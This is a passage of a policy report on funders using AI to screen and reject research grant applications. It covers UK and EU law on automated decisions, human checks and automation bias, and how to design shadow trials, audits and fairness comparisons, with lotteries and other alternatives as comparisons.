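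It is less clear that losing a grant has a significant enough effect. The GDPR's examples are online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A professor who misses out on £10,000 loses much less than a junior researcher whose next salary depended on the award. CRANE let early-career researchers request their own salaries, so some of its rejections may have resembled the recruitment example.

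Britain kept the EU rule after Brexit but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since early 2026, organisations have been allowed to make most significant decisions by software alone. They must tell the person affected about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask. The stricter rule still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement.

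British law therefore doesn't forbid AI-only rejection outright. If CRANE's rejections counted as significant decisions, their legality would depend on whether applicants had these safeguards. The call document describes no way to contest a decision. The second review gives applicants a human decision, but CRANE agreed to it only after the backlash.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to a purely British call, but it matters for funders such as "la Caixa". Its strictest general duties apply to uses it lists as high-risk, including software that selects job applicants, decides university admissions or assesses whether people are entitled to public benefits. The list doesn't mention research grants, so screening applications for ordinary project grants probably falls outside it. Screening for salaried fellowships or doctoral places might count as recruitment or education.

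For a high-risk system, the Act requires human overseers who can override its output and who stay alert to automation bias. People significantly affected by a decision can also ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

### When a quick check is a human decision

A funder that has people check each rejection avoids Article 22 only if the check is real. In guidance from 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person checking needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a funder probably couldn't avoid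 Article 22 by having people approve the software's rejections without looking at the applications.

The "la Caixa" scheme looks fairly safe on this legal test, because the checkers know the programme, either of them can overturn a flag alone, and they overturned 38 per cent of flags in 2025. But the test covers only whether a person really made the decision, not whether the decision was good. The two checkers who turned down a future winner in 2022 may have fully met it.

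The time checkers spend is more informative than their rescue rate. In the two and a half minutes that screeners had in the MIT Solve experiment, someone could read about 600 words, or 15 per cent of a full-length CRANE proposal. That may be enough to see that a project has nothing to do with cyber security, but not to judge whether its method would work. A quick check can therefore be a real decision about whether a proposal fits the call while adding little to the AI's judgement of its merit.

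A person chose the cut-off, but this does little to make up for the lack of a human check. Someone who tells the software to remove the bottom half decides how many applications to reject without making a decision about any particular one.

### Doing the work or answering for it

CRANE promised that reviewers could use AI but would be accountable for the result. The European Research Council (ERC) has stricter guidelines, which require reviewers to do the evaluation themselves. The ERC forbids them to read an AI summary in place of the full proposal, to edit a review that AI has drafted, or to ask AI whether their own review has missed something important. They may use AI to polish their language or look up information on the topic, as long as they keep the proposal confidential.

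The two approaches differ most on AI-drafted reviews. A reviewer who carefully corrects an AI draft and signs it is accountable for it, but the ERC would still say that she had delegated the evaluation. The MIT Solve experiment gives the ERC's view some support, because people who saw the AI's verdict first gave different answers from those who didn't. The ERC's guidelines bind reviewers and panel members and don't directly address screening by the funder itself. But the ERC regards any use of AI to understand or evaluate a proposal as delegation, so using AI to screen for merit would break its principle against delegation even if people checked the rejections.

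The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025) accepts AI for administrative stages, including pre-screening, but opposes it for peer review and final funding decisions. However, when a pre-screen rejects an application, that is a final decision, as it was for the half of CRANE's applicants whom the AI turned down. Allowing AI to sort applications but never reject them would avoid this problem, but would also give up most of the savings.

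### UKRI's plans

In September, the same month as the CRANE story, UKRI announced that it wants to cut grant processing times by at least half by 2031 while "maintaining the centrality of human judgment to funding decisions". These aims conflict when the judgement takes time. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, reports that UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, told MPs the organisation had "gulped" when he set the target.

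UKRI announced eight measures. The closest to a human check is initial triage by its own staff, who will be able to reject applications without outside review. UKRI is working on desk rejection with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland. Staff triage guarantees that a person makes the decision, but not that the person knows the field, and a hurried generalist might judge an unusual idea no better than an algorithm would.

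UKRI will first test AI on past applications. This order is much safer than CRANE's, because a mistake in the trial harms no applicant. But UKRI describes staff triage and AI assessment as separate measures. Testing each on its own would not show how well staff catch the AI's mistakes when they see its verdict first.

UKRI's existing misconduct rules don't fill the gap. *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* allows UKRI to reject an individual's applications, or bar that person from applying, if it learns of proven misconduct with generative AI. These penalties are for individuals who break the rules, and a network that announces in advance that it may use AI has not obviously broken any. CRANE had promised confidentiality and process norms "broadly consistent with EPSRC practice", which left it room to interpret them. UKRI could prevent this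 by attaching its own assessment rules to the grants it gives such networks.

### What applicants and reviewers accept

Researchers seem to object more to AI judging work than to AI helping reviewers. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of about 5,000 researchers, more than 60 per cent thought it inappropriate for AI to write the first version of a peer review report, while 57 per cent accepted using it to answer questions about the paper. The survey was about journals, where a rejected author can try elsewhere straight away. Grant applicants usually have fewer alternatives, so they may be less tolerant of AI review.

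The same division appears outside research. In a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, people thought algorithms were as fair as managers at assigning work and setting schedules, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. This suggests that applicants would accept software that checks a budget cap more readily than software that judges their ideas.

Applicants also resent signs that nobody has engaged with their work. In 2023, applicants to the Australian Research Council complained that some reviewers' reports merely repeated their applications, according to Research Professional News' *Furore over use of AI to assess research proposals* (2023). One report ended with the words "regenerate response", a button label in ChatGPT at the time. Those applicants nominally had human reviewers, so a funder can't expect to satisfy applicants just by assigning a person to review their work.

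"la Caixa" had people check the rejections, but Science|Business reported that the foundation's own evaluators were sceptical of the screen too. The publication called the idea contentious because language models can't understand proposals or explain their decisions.

### Whether notice, reasons and appeals help

Notifying applicants about the AI helped CRANE little, probably because the notice was vague. An applicant who reads that AI may help with initial assessment can't tell that it may reject her outright. To make an informed choice, she would need to know what the tool assesses, what share of applications it rejects and whether anyone reads the rejected ones.

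A 2009 meta-analysis by Donald Truxillo and others found that job applicants thought a selection process was fairer when they received an explanation. A wrong explanation may have the same effect. A funder whose software gave wrong reasons as often as MIT Solve's did might therefore get fewer complaints without making fewer mistakes.

In 2022, Henrietta Lyons, Tim Miller and others asked people how they would want to appeal against an algorithm's decision about them. They preferred a review by a human, a chance to take part and a quick result, and they thought human reviews that let them take part were the fairest. These were hypothetical choices by members of the public, but they closely match what British law now requires for significant automated decisions.

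A human check can leave an applicant with fewer rights than no check at all. If software alone rejects her and the effect is significant, she can contest the decision and demand that a person review it. If two people look at the application first and their involvement counts as meaningful, she loses those particular rights. The funder can then lawfully refuse any appeal, even if the check took only minutes.

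The position at "la Caixa" is roughly the same. Its 2025 rules still excluded appeals, a gap that Carbonell Cortés and colleagues had acknowledged the year before. The case for allowing appeals is stronger now that a rejection also brings a one-year bar.

The number of full reviews saved would depend on how many applicants appealed. If everyone rejected in 2025 had appealed and every appeal had led to full peer review, the screen would have saved none. If one in five had appealed, the foundation would still have saved about 183 of the 228. Nearly every applicant thinks her work deserves a proper reading, so the appealed applications might not be much better than the other rejected ones. Asking applicants for a short statement of what the checkers had misunderstood might discourage weaker appeals.

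An appeal's usefulness also depends on the grounds allowed. In its main research programmes, the EU lets applicants challenge how an evaluation was run but not the scientific judgement. Such an appeal would catch a misapplied eligibility rule, but it wouldn't have helped the "la Caixa" applicant whose unusual project was rejected in 2022 by two checkers who had followed the procedure correctly. CRANE's applicants had a simpler complaint, but they couldn't make it until they learned that nobody had read their work.

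## How to evaluate a pilot for accuracy, fairness and cost

CRANE's second review will audit its AI's rejections, but only after applicants have been rejected. A funder can run the same test before a screen rejects anyone, and keep checking a sample of rejections afterwards. In a competition the size of the one at "la Caixa", a single trial round can show whether the scheme loses many good applications, but showing that it loses very few takes trials over several years or at several funders. The screen would save about 8 per cent of the reviewing.

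### Setting a limit on wrongful rejections

Before the trial, the funder should write down how many good applications it is willing to lose. Overall accuracy is a poor basis for this limit. In the Indian test, the language model agreed with the committee on 72 per cent of proposals, even though it flagged more than half of those the committee had selected. Software that rejected every proposal would have agreed with the committee on 66 per cent. Nagarajappa and colleagues argue for judging a screen mainly by recall rather than overall accuracy.

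The limit on wrongful rejections should count applications that full peer review would have shortlisted, and the funder should report separately how many of those would have won. How strict the limit can be depends on how many confirmed rejections the funder can check. The 2025 round at "la Caixa" had 714 applications, 122 flags and 76 confirmed rejections. If all 76 had gone through full peer review and none had reached the shortlist, the foundation could have been 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 4 per cent of its rejections, or three applications a round, were wrongful.

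Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 audited rejections without an error, or four years at 76 a year, and longer if the audit finds any errors.

| Wrongful rejections found | Audited rejections needed to show a rate below 1% | Years at 76 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 4 |
| 1 | 470 | 6 |
| 2 | 630 | 8 |
| 3 | 770 | 10 |

Even a screen with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would usually fail the 300-case test. It would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 audits without an error.

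A 1 per cent limit is therefore too strict for going live. A more practical plan is to go live once a shadow trial rules out error rates above 4 per cent, then work towards 1 per cent through audits during live use. The 2022 trial at "la Caixa" would not have met this condition, because one error in 86 only rules out rates above about 5.5 per cent. Under this plan, the foundation would have run a second shadow round before it rejected anyone.

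### A shadow trial with control cases

The shadow trial should cover a whole round. Every application goes through full peer review as usual, the algorithm flags some of them, and the checkers read those without affecting the outcome.

The funder should also add control cases, which are strong applications that the algorithm didn't flag. Since the check doesn't affect the outcome, it can take place after the expert reviews are in, when the funder can pick controls from the shortlist. The checkers must not know the results, so nobody on that year's interview panels should take part.

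Using 40 shortlisted applications as controls would give a rough measure of the checkers' skill. If the checkers let 32 through, or 80 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 65 to 90 per cent. Using all 80 finalists would narrow it to between 70 and 87 per cent at the same pass rate. The funder should also add some ordinary unflagged applications, or the checkers may realise that any application unlike the flagged ones is a finalist.

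The result will probably overstate how well the checkers perform, because most finalists are conventional projects that the algorithm rated well, while the winners that an algorithm flags are more likely to be unusual. Funders should include as many unusual finalists as they can find and report the catch rate for those separately.

The trial can also measure automation bias. Two checkers read each application with the algorithm's decision to flag it or not shown, and two others read it with that decision hidden. This gives the funder two complete sets of decisions on the same applications. Checkers differ in temperament, so each should read some applications under each condition. With 122 flagged applications, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant result if the two rescue rates differed by about 18 percentage points. The MIT Solve experiment suggested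 a difference of about 25 points for "la Caixa", so one round should be enough to detect an effect of that size.

The funder should compare how many finalists checkers rescue in each version and how many needless rescues they make, as well as their overall rescue rates. A higher rescue rate among checkers who can't see the flags isn't enough to show that hiding the flags works better.

With 40 finalists and 40 ordinary applications as controls, the pile would hold 202 applications. If four people read each one, they would make 808 quick checks. If a check takes a quarter as long as a full review, the checks would take as long as 202 full reviews, slightly more than the screen would later save in a year.

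If the trial appears to find a wrongful rejection, the funder should send that application to three new reviewers, mixed in with a few other finalists. Reviewers often disagree, so some apparent errors will be due to chance. If the new reviewers also rate the application highly, the scheme has probably wrongly rejected a strong application.

### Audits during live use

Once the screen is live, the funder should send a random sample of confirmed rejections to full peer review each year. The reviewers shouldn't know which applications these are, and any that score well enough should be eligible for funding. The scores test the screen and can also be used to retrain the algorithm, which would otherwise have only its own past rejections to train on.

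The sample size is a compromise. Auditing all 76 rejections would eliminate the saving. Auditing 20 would take 60 full reviews and give each rejected applicant about a one in four chance of a full reading. At 20 a year, it would take 15 years to audit 300 rejections.

A sample of 20 rejections can still reveal that a scheme has gone badly wrong. If 10 per cent of all rejections were wrongful, the sample would contain at least one wrongful rejection 88 per cent of the time. Finding two would be a good reason to suspend the screen, since that would happen less than 2 per cent of the time if only 1 per cent of all rejections were wrongful.

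The funder can learn more from the same 20 reviews by focusing on projects where errors are most likely. If the checkers mark ten of the 76 projects as unusual, the funder could audit all ten, plus ten chosen at random from the other 66. To estimate the total number of errors, it would count each error found in the random ten as 6.6 errors. This gives better information about unusual projects but worse information about the rest.

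Carbonell Cortés and colleagues recommend logging every flag, whatever the checkers decide. Funders should also publish the counts for every round:

- applications received, flagged, rescued and rejected;
- rescues on which both checkers agreed, and those that only one wanted;
- rescued applications that reached the shortlist, and those that won;
- rejections audited, and how many of those reached the shortlist or won;
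- control cases that the checkers would have rejected.

At "la Caixa", outsiders can follow the first line for 2023 and 2025, and the third only for 2023.

### Pooling results across years and funders

Four funders that each audited 76 rejections could together reach 300 in a year. They would need the same definition of a wrongful rejection and the same rule for combining two checkers' opinions. The pooled error rate would be an average, so good results from some schemes could mask poor results from another, but each funder's own audits would limit this risk. If 4 per cent of one funder's rejections were wrongful, its 76 audits would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding none.

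Pooling results across years has a different weakness, because a funder that retrains its models every year tests a slightly different screen each time. Small updates probably matter little, but the count should start again after a change of model or the addition of a new subject area.

### Comparing groups of applicants

A funder should compare at least three rates between groups: how often the algorithm flags their applications, how often checkers rescue the flagged ones, and how often the confirmed rejections are wrongful. It should read the first two together, because checkers can cancel out a gap in the algorithm's flagging. If the algorithm flags 20 per cent of women's applications and 15 per cent of men's, and checkers rescue 45 per cent of the women's flagged applications and 27 per cent of the men's, the scheme rejects 11 per cent of each group's applications. Replacing these checkers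 with stricter ones would bring the gap back.

One round can reveal only a large gap between the flag rates for women and men. With 714 applications, 40 per cent of them from women, and 17 per cent flagged overall, a funder could reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points, such as 22 per cent against 14. It would miss a difference of 21 per cent against 15 about half the time. Detecting a 4-point gap would take four rounds, and a 2-point gap would take 16.

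Rescue rates are even harder to compare between women and men, because only flagged applications count. With 49 flagged applications from women and 73 from men, the gap would have to be about 25 percentage points to be detectable. Wrongful rejections are so rare that no single funder of this size could compare them by group. If 30 of the 76 confirmed rejections were of applications from women and an audit of all 30 found no errors, the true error rate for women could still be as high as 10 per cent.

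Pooling helps here too, but simply adding up the totals can show a gap between women and men even when two funders each receive 1,000 applications and each flags both groups at the same rate.

| | Women flagged | Men flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Funder A | 30 of 300 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Funder B | 180 of 600 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Totals added together | 210 of 900 (23%) | 190 of 1,100 (17%) |

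The 6-point gap in the last row arises only because more women apply to the funder that flags more. Calculating the gap within each funder and then averaging the gaps corrects for this. The same applies to subject areas within one funder and to different years.

A gap in flag rates also doesn't prove that the algorithm is unfair, since reviewers might have scored the groups' applications differently too. A shadow trial allows a better test, which is to compare the scores reviewers give to flagged applications from women and from men. If the women's scores are higher, the algorithm probably applied a higher standard to women. This test uses every flagged application instead of a handful of errors. With groups of 49 and 73 applications, it could detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. It would still miss any bias that the algorithm shares with the reviewers.

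The funder should choose its comparisons in advance. Gender, career stage, region, type of institution, native language and subject could easily require ten comparisons. If those ten are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

### What the screen saves

At "la Caixa", each application in full peer review gets three reviews, and each flagged application gets two quick checks. Under the rules of the "la Caixa" Foundation's HealthCare call, applications go to a fourth reviewer only if they might still be shortlisted, so three is a fair estimate of the reviews that each application removed by the screen would have received.

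In 2025 the 76 confirmed rejections saved 228 full reviews, while the 122 flags required 244 quick checks. The scheme therefore saved time if a check took less than 93 per cent as long as a full review. The foundation has not published how long a check takes, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say only that it takes much less effort than a full review. The table shows the saving under several assumptions.

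| Time per check, as a share of a full review | Cost of 244 checks, in full reviews | Net saving | Share of all 2,142 reviews | Net saving after auditing 20 rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 204 | 9.5% | 144 |
| 25% | 61 | 167 | 7.8% | 107 |
| 50% | 122 | 106 | 4.9% | 46 |
| 93% | 228 | 0 | 0% | −60 |

If a check takes a quarter as long as a review, the screen saves the equivalent of 167 reviews, or the work of about 19 reviewers at the average load in 2022. Needless rescues reduce this saving but are unlikely to eliminate it, because at that speed checkers would have to rescue 83 per cent of the flagged proposals before the scheme stopped saving time.

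The financial saving is small. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues put the cost of the whole selection process at about 3 per cent of the programme's funding. On the 2023 budget of just over €25 million, that is roughly €750,000. Even if expert reviews accounted for all of that cost, saving 7.8 per cent would be worth less than €60,000 a year, and the real figure is lower because interviews also cost money. The saving would have to cover the unpublished costs of building three models, retraining them every year and running them on private servers.

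Many of the checkers in the 2022 trial doubted that the scheme was worth it for such a small programme. The foundation replied that it mainly wanted to reduce reviewers' workload and send them better proposals, so any reduction helped. It also said the programme was a proof of concept for larger ones. The argument about scale is sound, because a funder with ten times as many applications would save about ten times as many reviews, while the models would cost little more to build.

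The value lost by rejecting the wrong projects could easily outweigh the saving. When the screen rejects a project that would have won funding, the money goes to a runner-up, so the loss is the difference in value between the two. At the error rate found in 2022, the scheme would reject 0.9 such projects a round. The average grant in 2023 was about €760,000, and the saving would disappear if each rejected project was worth more than its replacement by about 9 per cent of that amount. At the highest error rate compatible with the trial, about four such projects a round, a difference of less than 2 per cent would cancel the saving.

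Nobody knows the true difference in value between a would-be winner that a screen rejects and the runner-up funded in its place. Reviewers agree with each other so weakly that the runner-up may often be as good. But screens probably wrongly reject unusual projects more often than ordinary ones, and a few of the unusual projects may be worth far more than an average grant.

### Alternatives to the algorithm

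A funder could reduce its reviewers' workload in other ways. The next table applies the same assumptions to each option, with 714 applications, three full reviews per application and quick readings that take a quarter as long as a full review.

| Method | Full reviews saved, out of 2,142 |
|---|---|
| Algorithm with two checkers per flag | 167 |
| Staff triage: one quick reading of everything, 76 rejected | 50 |
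| Short first-stage applications: two quick readings of each, one third invited to apply in full | 1,071 |
| Applicants reviewing each other | 0, but no reviewers to recruit |
| A limit that cuts applications by a tenth | 214 |
| Algorithm and checkers, then a lottery in place of expert review | 2,081 |
| Lottery only for applications tied at the funding line | 0 |

Staff triage saves less than an algorithm because someone has to read every application. To match the algorithm's saving, staff would have to reject about 115 applications instead of 76. But their time may be cheaper than an expert's, and they don't need an archive to train on. UKRI is testing the idea but has not reported any results. Its trial should record how many eventual winners staff would have rejected, so that this number can be compared with an algorithm's.

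Short first-stage applications save far more and spare most applicants from writing a full proposal, but they also reject far more people on a brief reading. If two quick readers were as reliable as the British reviewers in the study by Thelwall and colleagues, which is a generous assumption, they would turn away more than a third of the applications that would have made a shortlist of 80. A second full review would disagree with the first almost as often, so most of those losses reflect noise among reviewers. Even so, a short form that removes two thirds of applications should concern a funder at least as much as an algorithm that removes a tenth.

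When applicants review each other, the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. With 714 applicants, each would review three other applications. Every application gets a full reading, so there are no screening rejections to audit. The obvious risk is that applicants mark down their rivals. UKRI plans to expand the method after what it calls promising trials by two of its research councils, but its announcement gives no figures on accuracy or time.

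Limits on applications cost the funder little but are hard to evaluate. UKRI plans to work with research organisations to manage demand where it expects many applications. If universities choose which proposals to submit, they may reject good ones in an internal process that has no published counts and that nobody can audit. An evaluation would then have to compare groups among everyone who wanted to apply, and the funder has no list of those people.

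### The lottery that "la Caixa" declined

At the workshop after the 2022 trial, the checkers suggested a lottery among the applications that passed the initial screening, which they thought would be cheaper and fairer. The foundation had already discussed the idea internally. According to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, the foundation feared that a lottery straight after the screening would fund weak work, because about 30 per cent of the remaining proposals were immature. It also ruled out a lottery after peer review because it considers the interviews essential.

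The first objection is strong. If the foundation had filled its 80 interview places at random from the 638 applications left in 2025, each application that reviewers would have shortlisted would have had a 12.5 per cent chance of an interview. A draw may treat everyone equally, but it would lose far more good applications than the algorithm does.

The second objection depends on how well interviews pick out the best finalists, which the foundation hasn't shown. But a lottery at that stage wouldn't save any expert reviews, so it wouldn't address the problem the screen is meant to solve.

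Most funders that use lotteries run them after a quality check. Nature's *When the best decision is no decision* (2026) reports a new wave of funders using them to break ties between top proposals. For example, the Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots since 2022 between applications near the funding line that its statistical model can't separate. An opinion article, The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026), argues that a lottery among proposals above a quality threshold saves time and makes explicit the part luck has always played.

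The British Academy has gone further, drawing lots among all small-grant applications that meet its quality threshold. A Chinese summary of the *Nature* feature, 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), reports that applications rose by about 70 per cent and that the share from Asian applicants rose from 13 to 19 per cent. According to 冯's *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (2026), the Academy has extended the trial to 2028. A rise in applications suits a funder that wants to reach people who had given up applying, but it also adds to the funder's workload. With 70 per cent more applications, the Academy would have to spend 41 per cent less time on each to keep its total workload the same.

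A German scheme holds the lottery first, to decide who may submit a full application. 虎嗅网 reports that a university innovation foundation in Hamburg cut the estimated cost of reviewing by about 68 per cent this way, while women's share of the winners rose from 38 to about 47 per cent. This result and the British one both compare one period with another, so other changes may explain part of each. The saving is still several times that of the "la Caixa" screen. However, the lottery eliminates some strong applicants at random, and critics quoted in the same article object that a draw can't select projects for how they fit into existing research.

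A screen also saves less as weak applications become rarer. If 5 per cent fell below the quality threshold, as *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports for the EU's postdoctoral fellowships, a screen that caught all of them in a pool of 714 would save only about 107 reviews, before subtracting the work of any checks. To save more, a funder would have to choose between competent applications, and a lottery looks less arbitrary by comparison when that is the choice.

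### How existing guidance compares

The fullest guidance for funders is the Research on Research Institute's 2025 handbook by Newman-Griffis and colleagues. They recommend testing a model on past applications that were kept out of its training, then piloting it on a few cases before wider use. Once the model is in use, they suggest periodically assessing a subset of cases without AI and comparing the results. This is the right principle for auditing rejections, but their example is sorting proposals by topic, which staff can check quickly. Checking a rejection takes three expert reviews, so the sample size matters much more, and they don't suggest one.

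The handbook also lists accuracy, precision, recall and the F-measure as performance measures. The F-measure combines precision and recall into one number, usually with equal weight. That suits a task where both kinds of mistake are equally serious, but here one adds a few hours of reading and the other may deny an applicant a grant. Newman-Griffis and colleagues leave each funder to decide when a system is good enough. Funders differ in what they can tolerate, but unless they set a limit in advance, almost any result can seem acceptable. For example, the handbook describes one funded project among 86 rejections as "a high level of accuracy".

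For live calls, the handbook proposes a randomised trial of manual against AI-assisted prioritisation, with people overseeing every decision. The funder would then compare the awards and the time saved. This design is good for measuring time but far too weak for testing accuracy, because so few applications win. If a screen rejected 5 per cent of the would-be winners in a competition like the one at "la Caixa", a comparison of award rates would need about 120,000 applications in each group to detect the loss reliably. A shadow trial needs far fewer because it compares the screen's decision on each application with the result of full review of the same application. The handbook also points funders to the "la Caixa" trial as a starting point, which is better advice than the randomised design.

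The conditions for success that Carbonell Cortés and colleagues drew from that trial include deciding which type of error matters most, running a pilot and allowing appeals. They don't include a continuing audit of rejected applications, so a funder could meet every condition and still not know how many good applications it had rejected since the pilot.

Almeida (2026), in *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, separates formal eligibility, the interpretation of a call's rules, and merit. A funder should set a different limit on wrongful rejections for each. It can aim for none on formal eligibility, but on merit it has to allow for disagreement among reviewers. If a screen combines these categories, as the Indian one did by adding exclusion rules to a judgement of fit, the funder should report the errors in each separately. Otherwise, errors caused by a badly written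 rule could be mistaken for differences of opinion.
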